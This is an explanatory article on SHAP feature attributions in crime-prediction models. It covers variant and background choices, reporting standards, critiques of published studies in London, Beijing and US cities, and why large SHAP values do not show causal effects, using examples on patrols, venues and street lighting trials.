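Janzing and colleagues take a firmer position and say that the interventional definition is the right one. Lundberg and Lee had originally defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used interventional ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was correct all along, and that researchers who try to "improve" it are making it worse. Their reasoning is causal, but only about the computer. They distinguish between a feature of the world and the number that someone enters into the algorithm. The "intervention" changes the number, so it involves no claim about what opening or closing a bar would do to theft. (*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes another variant, which adds assumptions about how the features influence each other.)

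Interventional SHAP can produce impossible cells. With the Newark data, for example, it can combine six months without a robbery from one cell with a high running average of robberies from another. No such row exists, so the model could not have learned what to predict for it.

These invented rows can determine the result. Suppose that venues and high past theft always occur together, so that 50 cells have both and 50 have neither. The original theft model and the one that ignores venues then make identical predictions for every real cell: 12 thefts where both features are present and 2 where neither is. For a cell with both, interventional SHAP attributes 2 of the 5 thefts above the average to the venue in the first model and none in the second. This difference comes entirely from the models' predictions for cells with only one of the two features, which don't exist in the data. Conditional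 SHAP attributes 2.5 thefts to each feature in both models.

Conditional SHAP avoids impossible rows, but it requires estimating which values normally occur together. That was easy with two yes-or-no features. Newark's 555 cells over 48 months give at most 26,640 rows, and once several detailed features are known, there may be no other row with the same values. The analyst then needs another model to estimate the remaining features. Chen and colleagues list options ranging from a bell-shaped joint distribution to a neural network, and errors in any of them would carry over into the SHAP values.

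For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend using interventional SHAP by default and discussing conditional values where features are related by construction, such as a six-month total and a running average. Analysts can also treat all the lagged-crime columns as a single player, so that the calculation takes their values together from the same background row and keeps them consistent. Adding up the columns' separate SHAP values afterwards would not fix the problem, because the calculation would already have used rows with impossible combinations of values.

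### The choice of background data

Even after choosing interventional SHAP, the analyst still has to decide which cells to compare with. The original theft model gives these values for the same busy cell:

| Background | Comparison | Baseline | SHAP value of B | SHAP value of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 cells | An average cell | 6.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| The 40 cells with neither feature | A quiet cell | 2 | 4 | 6 |
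| The 50 cells with a venue | Other nightlife cells | 10.4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| The 50 cells with high past theft | Other high-theft cells | 10.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

All four rows are correct. The venue gets zero in the third row because every cell in that background has a venue, which doesn't mean that the model ignores venues. A commander who wants to know why this nightlife area needs more officers than the others should use the third row. A chart for the whole city would normally use the first.

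The choice of background months also affects the explanation. Newark's weather readings are the same in every cell, so each weather feature gets a SHAP value of exactly zero if the background comes only from the month being explained. That background suits deciding where to send officers this month, but not explaining why the forecast is higher in July than in January.

The background also affects comparisons between features. Suppose a linear model adds one theft for a bus stop and one for a nightclub, and 90% of background cells have a bus stop while 10% have a nightclub. By the formula above, a cell with both gets 0.1 for the bus stop and 0.9 for the nightclub. Sundararajan and Najmi see this kind of result as a failure of symmetry, since the model treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues reply that the more unusual value does more to explain why a cell differs from the average.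 That is a fair defence, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that the model adds more thefts for nightclubs than for bus stops.

Small backgrounds also add random error. According to Filom and colleagues, the mean squared error is typically inversely proportional to the number of background cases, so using four times as many cases halves the typical error. Small backgrounds are especially likely to miss rare features. If one of Newark's 555 cells contained a stadium, a random sample of 100 rows would miss it about five times in six, and every cell without a stadium would then get exactly zero for that feature.

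Liu and colleagues note that the standard interventional software used at most 100 background cases, so an analyst who supplies 1,000 should check how many it used. They propose a faster algorithm, FastPD, which processes the background cases once in advance. Its running time therefore grows with the number of background cases plus the number of explained cases, instead of their product.

### Current software defaults

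An analyst may choose a variant without noticing, by leaving out one argument in the code. Since version 0.47, the tree explainer in the SHAP library has defaulted to interventional SHAP if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent SHAP if not. The earlier default was "interventional", so "default settings" alone does not identify the variant a paper used. The explainer has no setting for conditional SHAP in the sense used here.

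The SHAP library's documentation says the interventional option handles related features according to "the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites Janzing and colleagues. Janzing and colleagues explicitly rule out interpreting the values as causal effects on crime, although a reader could take the documentation's wording that way.

XGBoost's own function for feature contributions computes path-dependent values. Wettenstein and colleagues explain that the SHAP library calls XGBoost's code to compute these values. They acknowledge that the path-dependent method can explain equivalent trees differently, but say it remains the most widely used because it is fast. The release notes up to XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* list no change of variant. If researchers say only that they applied TreeSHAP to XGBoost in a crime study, the values they report could therefore well be path-dependent.

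Redrawing a path-dependent SHAP chart in probabilities also changes the variant, because the SHAP library's probability option works only with interventional SHAP. Some of the bars may therefore change because of the new variant rather than the change of units.

### What a report should disclose

Sarpong and Commey (2026) classify methods that divide a prediction among its features by five choices: the value function, the reference data, the path from reference to case, the way of altering inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network. For SHAP on trees, the first two matter most. They argue that a paper that reports SHAP values without stating such choices has reported an "underdetermined quantity". They propose a ten-item checklist, applied here to an invented theft study:

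| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model, training data and explained output | XGBoost trained on monthly cell data; log-odds of any recorded theft |
| Definition of features and any processing for display | Lagged-crime columns grouped; signs removed before averaging |
| Reference data | 1,000 random cells from the forecast month |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Calculation or sampling method | TreeSHAP |
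| Properties satisfied | Shapley's four properties and Dummy |
| Approximations, random seeds and uncertainty | Seed for the background sample; range over 20 samples |
| Sanity check | Values change when the model is retrained on shuffled outcomes |
| Test of faithfulness or stability | Change in prediction when the top features are replaced |
| Known problems in this setting | Past-crime measures overlap; some invented rows are impossible |

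This is Sarpong and Commey's proposal, not an agreed standard. In their example, a credit model with 1,000 reference cases, they report no sampling error because TreeSHAP is exact. Its values are exact for those 1,000 cases, but another 1,000 would give somewhat different values. For path-dependent SHAP, the report should also include the fitted trees, because the values can't be reproduced from the model's predictions alone.

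If there is only room for a caption, it should at least give the SHAP variant, the background data, the units and the software version, as in "Interventional SHAP values in log-odds, compared with 1,000 random cells from the same month, SHAP library 0.47."

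## What have crime studies found with SHAP?

Crime researchers who use SHAP usually fit a model to recorded crime, test it on held-out data, and then rank the features. An early example is *Interpretable machine learning models for crime prediction* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which used 17 variables to model thefts in public places in a Chinese city, called ZG in the paper. Busy commercial places tend to rank near the top in these studies. Researchers disagree much more about what a high rank means, and some misread the SHAP values.

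### Visits and theft in London

Chen, Bowers and Cheng (2025), in *The impacts of specific place visitations on theft patterns*, studied theft from the person, which includes pickpocketing. They counted the thefts that police recorded each month in 2020 and 2021 in each of Greater London's 4,835 small census areas, which average about 1,800 residents.

The features came from the phones of 1,979,081 people, equal to about 22% of London's population. When a phone stayed within 50 metres of a spot for at least five minutes, the researchers counted a stop and matched it to a nearby place. They left out stops at home, at work and between midnight and 6 a.m. They sorted the places into nine types, such as retail, transport, and "accommodation, eating and drinking", and counted weekday and weekend visits separately, which gave 18 features. The model did not use data on past crime, income or policing.

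They trained an XGBoost model on the first 19 months and tested it on the last five. Its R², the share of the variation in theft that the predictions account for, was 0.96 in training and 0.73 in testing. The gap suggests that the model partly memorised the training months, but 0.73 is still a good result for visit counts alone. The test was fairly easy, though, because it covered the same areas as the training data. It also used each month's visits to predict that month's thefts, so a patrol planner couldn't have made these predictions in advance. Rescaling the training and test data separately also meant that the model didn't have to predict whether theft across London would rise or fall.

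Weekday visits to places to stay, eat and drink had the highest mean absolute SHAP, 0.038, followed by weekend visits to the same places, at 0.030. Weekday visits to education and health sites came last. The theft counts were standardised, so the units are standard deviations of monthly theft. The 0.038 average is small because it includes thousands of quiet areas where visits hardly change the prediction. For the area around Oxford Circus, in the busiest part of the West End, the model predicted theft 8.43 standard deviations above the mean in February 2020.

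Chen and colleagues also tracked the SHAP values through the pandemic. For eating and drinking, retail and attractions, mean absolute SHAP was highest in February 2020, lowest in April, during the first lockdown, and rose again as restrictions eased. The areas with the highest values for eating and drinking moved from central to outer London. They interpret these shifts as a change in the impact of visits on theft.

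The analysis can't show whether a given number of visits came with more or less theft during lockdown. The study fitted one model to all the training months, including all three lockdowns, and gave it no feature for the month or the restrictions. An area with the same 18 visit counts in February and April would get the same prediction and the same SHAP values in both months. The plots therefore show that people went to different places and that the predictions changed with those visits. To detect a change in how visits relate to theft, the study would have had to fit separate models or add a lockdown feature.

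### Negative values and "protective" visits

According to Chen and colleagues, a positive SHAP value means that higher feature values raise the prediction, and a negative one that higher values lower it. They explain the negative bars the same way in a caption, as "more visitations meaning less theft". In the discussion, they suggest that negative values may represent "protective" effects of visitors.

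The sign of a SHAP value is relative to the baseline, so a negative value for visits may simply mean that few people came. Around Oxford Circus, weekday visits to transport sites fell from 6.25 standard deviations above the mean in February 2020 to 0.19 in April, and their SHAP value changed from positive to negative. The paper reports that these visits had started to have a negative impact on theft. This is a misreading, because the same change could occur in a model where more visits always raise predicted theft.

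The study's example from Croydon, in outer London, is harder to dismiss. Weekend visits to transport sites there fell from 3.77 to 0.32, yet the SHAP value went from negative to positive. The dot plot also shows negative SHAP values for retail in some areas with many weekend shoppers. High visit counts therefore sometimes lower this model's predictions. One possible reason is that bystanders deter thieves. Another is that the different visit counts rise and fall together, and a negative contribution from one corrects an excessive positive contribution from another.

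In their next paper, *Disentangling the impacts of collective mobility of residents and non-residents on burglary*, Chen, Bowers and Cheng (2026) repeated the mistake. They used the same areas, months and phone data to study burglary, separated visits by residents and non-residents, and added five measures of residents' movements and an official index of deprivation. The model did worse than the theft model, with an R² of 0.66 in training and 0.42 in testing. The police recorded fewer than one burglary per area per month on average, so chance has a large effect on the counts.

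Non-residents' visits ranked first, deprivation second and the time residents spent at home third. More time at home generally lowered the predictions, as one would expect if burglars avoid occupied houses. One of the deprivation index's seven components is a crime score, so deprivation's second place may partly reflect past crime.

During the first lockdown, the SHAP values for non-residents' visits turned negative across most of London. Fewer outsiders came, and the model predicted less burglary, just as it did for quiet areas before the pandemic. The paper calls this change in sign "a reversal in relationships", but its plot of SHAP values against visits shows that negative values occur mainly where there are few visits. Elsewhere, the paper correctly attributes one neighbourhood's fall in predicted burglary to a fall in the mobility measures.

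### Thresholds and area types in Beijing

Zhang and Zhu (2024), in *Nonlinear and spatially heterogeneous relationship between environmental factors and violent crime*, define the sign of a SHAP value correctly. They divided the Beijing plain into 10,281 750-metre squares and used 48 features, including past violence, shops, transport, housing and population. The crime data came from published court judgments rather than police files, so they include only cases that reached a verdict.

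The boosted model was small, with 49 trees, and was trained on data from 2016–2017 and tested on data from 2018–2019. Its test R² was 0.698, about 2.1 times that of linear regression and 1.3 times that of a random forest. Past violent crime in the same cell had the highest mean absolute SHAP value, at 0.116 crimes a year. This was about 5.5 times the value for neighbourhood shops and services, which ranked second at 0.021. The number of residents, retail outlets and restaurants came next. The value for past crime was more than three-quarters of the combined total for the other 47 features.

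Zhang and Zhu plotted each feature's SHAP values against the feature's values, fitted a curve to each plot, and found seven kinds of non-linear relationship. The contribution of resident population changed little below 10,000 residents per cell, rose steeply between 10,000 and 25,000, and then levelled off. The contribution of retail rose until a cell had about 250 outlets and then fell. A regression with one coefficient per feature would miss both patterns. These curves are among the more useful results in this literature because other researchers can look for the same thresholds in new data.

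Some of the curves fit the SHAP values much better than others. The R² of the fitted curve is 0.98 for past violent crime, 0.88 for residents and 0.60 for retail, but only 0.05 for the distance to the nearest bus stop. Zhang and Zhu still report a threshold of 300 metres from the bus stop curve, although it explains almost none of the variation in the SHAP values.

They also conclude that features act differently across the city, partly because no feature has the same sign in every cell. Mixed signs are weak evidence for this, because they also appear when a feature works the same way everywhere. Better evidence would be two cells with the same number of shops but clearly different SHAP values for shops. A plot in the London burglary paper provides this kind of evidence, showing how the contribution of deprivation varies with the number of outside visitors.

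Finally, Zhang and Zhu sorted the cells into six types with similar SHAP values and named most of the types after what "drives" violence there. One type is "driven by low-end industry", with repeated offences. In those cells, factories add an average of 0.011 crimes to the prediction, while past crime adds 2.55, over 200 times as much. The type is named after factories because they contribute more there than in the other five types, though they contribute very little in any of them. The commercial type's label fits better, because neighbourhood shops add 0.061 and other retail adds 0.040, both more than the 0.038 from past crime.

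The same two researchers and two co-authors also studied theft in Beijing. In *The Long-Term Theft Prediction in Beijing Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), they compared several algorithms and found that boosted trees predicted best. They again used SHAP to describe non-linear relationships, this time of six kinds, and to sort the cells into six types.

### Other cities

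*Predicting neighborhood-level violence from features of the physical and social environment* (Pear, Smirniotis and Kagawa, 2025) used 55 features of census tracts in two US cities, Cleveland and Detroit, from 2011 to 2019. Its main results are for Cleveland's 177 tracts. On a random fifth of the data held back for testing, the correlation between predicted and recorded counts was 0.89 for violent crime and 0.65 for violent crime with a firearm. Most of the tracts in the test data would also have been in the training data for other years, which makes the test easier than predicting an unfamiliar neighbourhood. The models predicted homicide poorly in both cities, so Pear and colleagues treat the rankings of features for homicide as only suggestive.

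For violent crime, the leading features were the number of two-to-four-home buildings per square mile, the density of the road network, and the number of commercial buildings per square mile. Poverty came fifth, and Pear and colleagues were surprised that buildings and land use outranked many of the social measures. The ranking may partly reflect their choice of outcome, which was crimes per square mile. A tract with more people per square mile will usually also have more homes, roads and crimes per square mile, and the list of features includes population but not population density. Both of the tracts' map coordinates were also in the top ten for violent crime, but Pear and colleagues left them out of the published table because they had included them only to control for location.

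For firearm violence, the density of badly damaged buildings ranked first. When the researchers removed 18 highly correlated features, accuracy hardly changed, but racial segregation and historic "redlining" grades, which rated neighbourhoods for mortgage risk, moved into the top ten.

Other researchers have taken their features from street photographs. *Measuring the Built Environment with Google Street View and Machine Learning*, an earlier study of Santa Ana, California, collected images every 20 metres along the city's streets. In *Analysing non-linearities and threshold effects between street-level built environments and local crime*, Lee, Ki and colleagues (2025) used such images to predict crime on each street segment there. Their best model was a deep neural network, not boosted trees, and it predicted future crime better than a standard regression for counts. Most streetscape features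 had non-linear relationships with crime, with thresholds, so patterns similar to the Beijing curves also appear in another city and with a different type of model.

*How well do street view images predict crime rates in London?* (Guo, Harris and Zhu, 2025) compared features from photographs with ordinary social and geographic data. The study sampled 1,000 small census areas and predicted crime rates in 500 others, which is harder than predicting later months in areas the model has already seen. The share of renters, the number of shops and other listed places, and access to transport were generally the best predictors in the random forest. The photographs improved accuracy for some crimes, such as criminal damage and arson. The most accurate models allowed relationships to vary across the city, and this gain in accuracy is stronger evidence of local variation than mixed SHAP signs are.

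An accuracy figure also depends on what the model has to tell apart. The Daegu study, *Correlation analysis between urban environment features and crime occurrence*, reports 89.7% accuracy in distinguishing the locations of crime reports from 370,000 random points. A random point can land on a hillside or in a field, so a model could do well at this task by learning where people are.

| Study | Outcome and area | Model | Test on held-back data | Leading features |
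|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (theft) | Monthly theft from the person, London census areas | XGBoost | R² 0.73, later months | Weekday, then weekend visits to places to stay, eat and drink |
| Chen and colleagues (burglary) | Monthly burglary, same areas | XGBoost | R² 0.42, later months | Non-residents' visits, deprivation, residents' time at home |
| Zhang and Zhu | Yearly violent crime, 750-metre cells in Beijing | Boosted trees | R² 0.698, later years | Past violence, neighbourhood shops, residents |
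| Pear and colleagues | Yearly violent crime, Cleveland census tracts | XGBoost | Correlation 0.89, random fifth | Buildings with 2–4 homes, road density, commercial buildings |
| Guo and colleagues | Crime rates, London census areas | Random forest | 500 other areas | Renting, number of listed places, access to transport |

Commerce and visitors rank near the top in all five studies, which agrees with a long line of criminology on how crime follows people's daily routines. Past crime ranks far above other features in the only one of the five known to include it separately. The rank of poverty and other social conditions varies a lot, but the models didn't all include the same features. The London theft model had no social features, so it ranked places to eat and drink only against other kinds of places. Overall rankings also hide local differences. *Comparing XAI techniques for interpreting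 short-term burglary predictions at micro-places* (Khalfa, Theinert and Hardyns, 2025) found that land use and buildings had the most influence overall in Ghent, Belgium, but that their influence varied substantially from place to place.

### How a ranking becomes advice

The London theft paper shows how easily researchers can move from describing a model to giving policy advice. Chen and colleagues use "impact" for the size of a SHAP value throughout, starting with the title. In the discussion, they suggest identifying areas where visits strongly influence theft, using this to plan "the deployment of specific management resources at specific places", and adjusting police patrols as visiting patterns change. They then state among the limitations that the study "does not provide causal inferences" and that anyone using it for policy should check the interpretation carefully against local knowledge.

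Some of this advice is compatible with that limitation. Sending officers where the model predicts many thefts requires only good predictions, not SHAP. But choosing to protect restaurants rather than shops because restaurants have the longer SHAP bar assumes that visits to restaurants cause the thefts.

In the burglary paper, Chen and colleagues recommend more patrols at peak hours and better home security in areas where burglary rises with non-residents' visits. Their burglary data are monthly, so they can't show what time of day burglaries happened. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed for stronger policy evidence.

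Zhang and Zhu give the most detailed advice. For features whose contribution rises steeply after a threshold, they want planners to keep new developments below that threshold. For features that lower the predictions, such as sports facilities, they encourage planners to exceed the threshold to strengthen the effect. But the mean absolute SHAP value of sports facilities is only 0.0008 violent crimes per cell per year. They also recommend more security around government offices, bus stops and underground stations. They take the radius from the SHAP curves, including the bus stop curve, which has an R² of 0.05. Their findings are correlational, and they leave causal analysis to future research.

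*A dose of nature to reduce sexual crimes* (2024) used a random forest and SHAP to study 5,155 sexual crimes in outdoor public spaces in the United States. It reports threshold values for a "satisfactory dose" of green landscape. Both the title and the word "dose" imply that green landscape reduces crime, but the analysis examined statistical relationships between landscape and crime.

Pear and colleagues are more careful. They call their study "hypothesis-generating" and recommend that researchers test the high-ranking features a city could change, especially land use and housing, in causal studies before anyone designs an intervention. But they too take the accuracy of their predictions as support for the idea that the local environment plays an important role in violence, even though a model can predict well from features that have no effect.

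## Does a large SHAP value mean that changing the feature would change crime?

A large SHAP value does not by itself mean that changing the feature would change crime. It describes how the model's output responds to its input data, not how crime responds to changes in the city. An analyst can change a cell's bar count from three to two, rerun the model and see the prediction fall by 0.5 thefts. But if the council closes one of those bars, its customers may move to the other two and the police may send a patrol elsewhere. The new prediction does not reflect these effects unless the training data include cells where the same things happened.

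Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, use the term "model intervention effect" for the change in a model's output when one feature is changed. For a yes-or-no feature, it is the prediction with the feature at 1 minus the prediction with it at 0, with every other feature held fixed. In their example, a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales changes its prediction when the sales figure is raised, although ice cream does not cause drownings. Interventional SHAP averages many edits of this kind. Sarpong and Commey note that most such methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and meet even less often.

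The bar's effect on thefts is a different comparison. For one cell in one month, it is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the number of thefts with the bar open and Y(0) is the number with it closed. Nobody can observe both. *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning* (Rehill and Biddle, 2023) points out that researchers therefore have no true effects to train a model on. They also have none to test it against, so the London theft model's accuracy on later months is evidence only of how well it predicts thefts.

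### Patrols that seem to cause theft

Suppose that each area has an underlying risk of theft, that every patrol prevents one theft, and that the police send patrols in proportion to risk:

thefts = risk − patrols

patrols = risk / 2

An average area has a risk of 8, so it gets 4 patrols and has 4 thefts. A busier area has a risk of 12, so it gets 6 patrols and has 6 thefts. A model given the number of patrols but not the risk will learn that thefts equal patrols everywhere, and it will predict new months perfectly as long as the police keep to their rule.

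For the busier area, the model predicts 6 thefts against a baseline of 4, so patrols get a SHAP value of +2. The choice of SHAP variant makes no difference because there is only one feature, and more data wouldn't help. An official who read the chart as a list of causes might withdraw two patrols to get rid of the two thefts. The model would then predict 4 thefts, but the area would have 12 − 4 = 8. Adding one patrol instead would reduce thefts to 5, while the model would predict 7.

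Risk is a confounder because it influences both the patrols and the thefts. Measuring risk and adding it to the model is not enough if the police follow their rule exactly, because "thefts equal patrols", "thefts equal half the risk" and "thefts equal risk minus patrols" then fit the data equally well. Their SHAP values for patrols in the busier area are +2, 0 and −2, respectively.

We can tell which formula is right only by comparing areas with the same risk but different numbers of patrols. If sick leave or a broken-down van sometimes changes the number of patrols, some areas with a risk of 12 will have 5 patrols and 7 thefts, and others will have 7 patrols and 5 thefts. A model with both features can then learn the true formula. SHAP then assigns +4 to risk and −2 to patrols, which still add up to +2.

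Besides patrols, planners place other things according to crime. *Reducing Crime Through Environmental Design* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) lists the strategic placement of street lights among the reasons to doubt older lighting studies. If a city puts extra lights on its most dangerous streets, the lights may get positive SHAP values even if they reduce crime.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where doctors tend to prescribe targeted cancer drugs to patients with more advanced disease. Its method applies Shapley's rule to the confounding itself. It subtracts the estimated effect of the treatment from the observed difference between treated and untreated cases, then divides the rest among the measured background variables. In the patrol example, one more patrol is associated with one more theft but causes one fewer,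 so the bias is 2 thefts per patrol, all of it due to risk. But the method assumes that the data include every confounder, so it can't detect this bias if the data have no measure of risk.

### A cause hidden behind past theft

A feature can also have a large effect and a SHAP value of zero. Suppose a nightlife venue adds 6 thefts a month to a cell that would otherwise have 3, and a model predicts next month's theft from past theft alone. It predicts 9 thefts for cells with a venue and 3 for the others. If half the cells have a venue, the baseline is 6. A cell with a venue then gets a SHAP value of +3 for past theft and 0 for the venue, although closing the venue would eventually prevent 6 thefts a month.

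Past theft is a mediator here, because the venue influences the prediction only through it. Tree models often behave this way when past crime is among their features, since the crime record already reflects the venue, the poor lighting and whatever else attracts thieves. The dominance of past crime in the Beijing study of violence therefore doesn't show that shops and housing matter little. They may add less to the prediction because the record of past violence already reflects their effects.

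The zero correctly describes the model. If the venue closed tomorrow, the prediction would stay at 9 until the record of past theft began to fall.

### A festival that seems to prevent theft

Including past crime in the model can also reverse the sign of another feature's SHAP value. Suppose each cell has a stable underlying level of theft that nobody measures, and a street festival adds 5 thefts in the month it takes place. Festivals are equally likely in quiet and busy cells. Two cells have an underlying level of 10. One held a festival last month and recorded 15 thefts, and the other recorded 10. Both will have 10 next month. The best prediction is therefore last month's thefts, minus 5 if there was a festival that month.

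If a tenth of the cells held a festival, the SHAP value of the festival is −5 × (1 − 0.1) = −4.5. On a chart, the festival appears to prevent more crime than anything else in the city, although it caused 5 thefts last month and will prevent none next month. The model uses it only to correct a misleading number in another column.

Statisticians call this suppression. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate it with a patient who may have eaten breakfast before a diabetes test. In their example, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates in the breakfast, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is normal after 100 units of carbohydrates. Without breakfast, the same reading is 40 too high, so diabetes is the likely explanation. For a given reading, a large breakfast therefore lowers the predicted risk, and carbohydrates get negative Shapley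 values, as if they protected against diabetes.

Both examples contain a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Breakfast and diabetes both raise glucose, and the festival and the underlying level both raise last month's thefts. Two causes that are unrelated in general become related among cases with the same value of the collider, because if one is high, the other is probably low.

A harmful feature can also get negative Shapley values, which make it look protective. In a second simulation by Martin and Haufe, a higher body mass index went with a higher risk of diabetes when they considered it alone. Its overall Shapley values turned negative once the calculation included glucose and average blood sugar, which depend on both body mass and diabetes. A similar effect could be one reason visits looked "protective" in the London theft study.

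### Adding causal knowledge to the calculation

Several researchers have changed the calculation to account for real-world causes. *Causal Shapley Values* does this by changing the value function. When it reveals that a cell has a venue, it also changes the unknown features as opening a venue would. In the venue example, past theft rises to 9 for every cell, and so does the average prediction. The venue contributes 3 if it comes first and nothing if past theft comes first, so its value is the average, 1.5. The method can also split this value into a direct part, which is zero here, and an indirect part that goes through past theft.

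Heskes and colleagues, who proposed the method, tried it on an XGBoost model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with one in December, both at about 13 degrees and with similar predictions. Ordinary Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of the prediction to the season, which influences temperature. The same issue would arise in a crime model that includes both month and weather.

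Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead use only the feature orders in which known causes come before their consequences. The venue then always comes before past theft and gets the full 3. Against a background of cells without a venue, it would get 6, which matches the effect of closing it. Frye and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000, placing age, sex, race and native country before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a relatively small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it carries information about marital status, occupation and working hours.

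Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley (causal context Shapley), is meant to handle suppression. It measures how the outcome varies with one feature when someone sets the other known features to their values instead of only observing them. If someone wrote 15 into the record of last month's thefts, the number would carry no information about the cell's underlying level, so there would be no reason to subtract anything for a festival. cc-Shapley therefore assigns the festival a value of zero, and it does the same for the breakfast.

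The table compares ordinary interventional SHAP with two of these methods.

| Feature in the example | Interventional SHAP | Causal Shapley value | Asymmetric Shapley value | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 patrols, where the average is 4 | +2 | +2 | +2 | Two extra patrols prevent 2 thefts |
| A venue, where half the cells have one | 0 | +1.5 | +3 | Closing it would in time remove 6 thefts |
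| A festival last month, where a tenth of cells had one | −4.5 | −2.25 | 0 | It added 5 thefts last month and changes nothing next month |

No method in the table corrects the attribution for patrols. Causal and asymmetric Shapley values still explain the model's prediction, and this model has learned the wrong thing about patrols. Even cc-Shapley, which uses the outcome itself, gives patrols +2. It removes false associations that come from the other features, but by design it keeps any association between the feature and the outcome, causal or not. Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values give the breakfast a false negative sign, as they do with the festival.

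All three methods also need causal knowledge that the data alone do not supply. Suppose that busy streets attract both venues and thieves, and that the venues have no effect on theft. The table of cells could be identical, with 9 thefts where there is a venue and 3 where there isn't. The causal Shapley value of the venue would be 0 instead of 1.5, only because the analyst drew a different causal diagram.

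The methods differ in how much causal knowledge they require. Asymmetric values can use a few known causes and treat the other features as usual. Causal values need at least a partial causal order, plus a judgement on whether the remaining correlations come from a common cause or from mutual influence. For cc-Shapley, the analyst needs the whole causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and must assume that there are no hidden common causes outside it. The underlying level of theft in the festival example is such a hidden cause. cc-Shapley is also hard to compute, because it needs two fitted models for each feature and each set of other features. With 30 features, there are about 537 million such sets for every feature.

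Software can infer the graph from data in special cases, such as linear relationships with a particular kind of noise. Frye and colleagues warn that the results vary greatly between these methods. For most crime data, someone would have to justify each arrow with knowledge from outside the data.

### When a SHAP pattern would match an effect

Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model's average response to a feature is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome. The data must include all the relevant variables, no feature may be a consequence of the outcome, and the model must exactly reproduce the probabilities in the data. They also assume that the data show every dependence the causal structure implies, so no two influences cancel out.

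Estimating the size of an effect requires two further conditions. The feature must vary among otherwise similar cells, and a change in one cell must not affect crime in another. All five conditions are hard to meet with crime data.

| Condition | Problem in crime data |
|---|---|
| The features include every common cause | The London theft model had no features for past crime, income or policing |
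| No feature is a consequence of the outcome | Police crackdowns, a leading feature in the Incheon study, may respond to crime in the same period |
| The model reproduces the probabilities precisely | Crimes are rare in most cells, so chance obscures the pattern |
| The feature varies among similar cells | Police and planners assign patrols and lights according to risk |
| A change in one cell does not affect others | Offenders and victims can move to the next street |

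The last problem does occur in practice. Vital City's *50 Years of Evidence*, a review of research on street lighting, describes a British study in which night-time crime fell by 14% on streets where councils had replaced yellow lights with white ones and rose by 13% on adjacent streets. The new lights on one street seem to have affected crime on the streets next to it.

A model that predicts well can still understate a feature's influence. Rehill and Biddle explain that techniques to keep machine-learning models from fitting noise also shrink the estimated effects of individual variables towards zero.

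Cheng and colleagues consider unmeasured causes. If none of the features is a cause or consequence of the unmeasured one, they rule out a causal reading. If at least one is, a causal reading is still possible, but some features may look like causes when they are not. The festival is an example, because it influences last month's thefts, which stand in for the unmeasured underlying level. To detect such features, they suggest checking whether each feature is related to the outcome on its own. The festival isn't, so an analyst could rule it out as a cause. In real cities this test will rarely exclude much, because festivals, bars, shops and bus stops all tend to be where people are, and so do thefts.

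The theorem also guarantees less than an official would want. It covers only direct causes, so the venue would still get zero. When some causes are unmeasured, a non-zero response doesn't reliably show whether the feature raises or lowers crime. In the example, patrols are a direct cause of the number of thefts, and the model responds to them, but in the wrong direction.

Even if every condition holds, the effect of changing a feature is the difference between two of its SHAP values, not the height of one bar. In the patrol model that includes risk, the SHAP value for patrols is −2 in an area with 6 patrols and −3 in an area with 7, so one more patrol prevents one theft. The difference equals the effect here because the model has no interactions. If it had them, SHAP would assign part of any joint effect to the other features.

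### What randomised trials have found

A randomised trial deals with confounding by assigning the change at random, so that underlying risk can't influence who gets it. Chalfin and colleagues did this with street lighting in New York. The police listed 80 of 340 public housing developments as having high crime and an apparent need for light. The researchers paired similar developments and randomly chose one of each pair to receive temporary lighting towers from March to August 2016. Each chosen development got at least two of the 397 towers, plus a random number more, scaled to the size of the site.

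The main outcome was serious outdoor crime at night, mostly robbery and felony assault. Chalfin and colleagues estimated that the average dose of lighting reduced it by 59% within the developments, or roughly two fewer crimes from the 3.6 or so that a typical development had in six months. The reduction was 36% when they included the surrounding two blocks to allow for crime that merely moved. Only about 11% of the serious crimes studied happen outdoors at night, according to NBER's *Bright Lights, Fewer Serious Crimes in New York City Projects*, so total serious crime fell by about 4%.

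These figures come from comparing developments that got many towers with others that got few. The simpler comparison, between developments with and without towers, showed a fall of only 12%, with a standard error of 19 percentage points, which is consistent with anything from a fall of about half to a rise of about a quarter. Chalfin and colleagues argue that this comparison understates the effect because some sites got very little extra light. They also checked the control developments, which got no towers but belonged to pairs that had been randomly assigned a dose, and found no clear relationship between that dose and crime. The trial is good evidence that the towers reduced crime, but the size of the reduction is uncertain because the analysis included only 39 treated developments.

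The city unexpectedly left the towers in place. In *Can Deterrence Persist?*, Mitre-Becerril, Tahamont and colleagues (2022) estimated, again using the differences in dose, that serious outdoor crime at night was 45% lower over three years. The simple comparison gave a reduction of about 10%, with a standard error of 10 points. Serious outdoor crime also fell by 39% in the daytime, when the lights were off. One possible reason is that people took the tall, noisy towers as a sign that the authorities were paying attention to the area. If so, ordinary street lights might reduce crime less. They are also much dimmer, at 5,000 to 35,000 lumens compared with about 600,000 for each tower.

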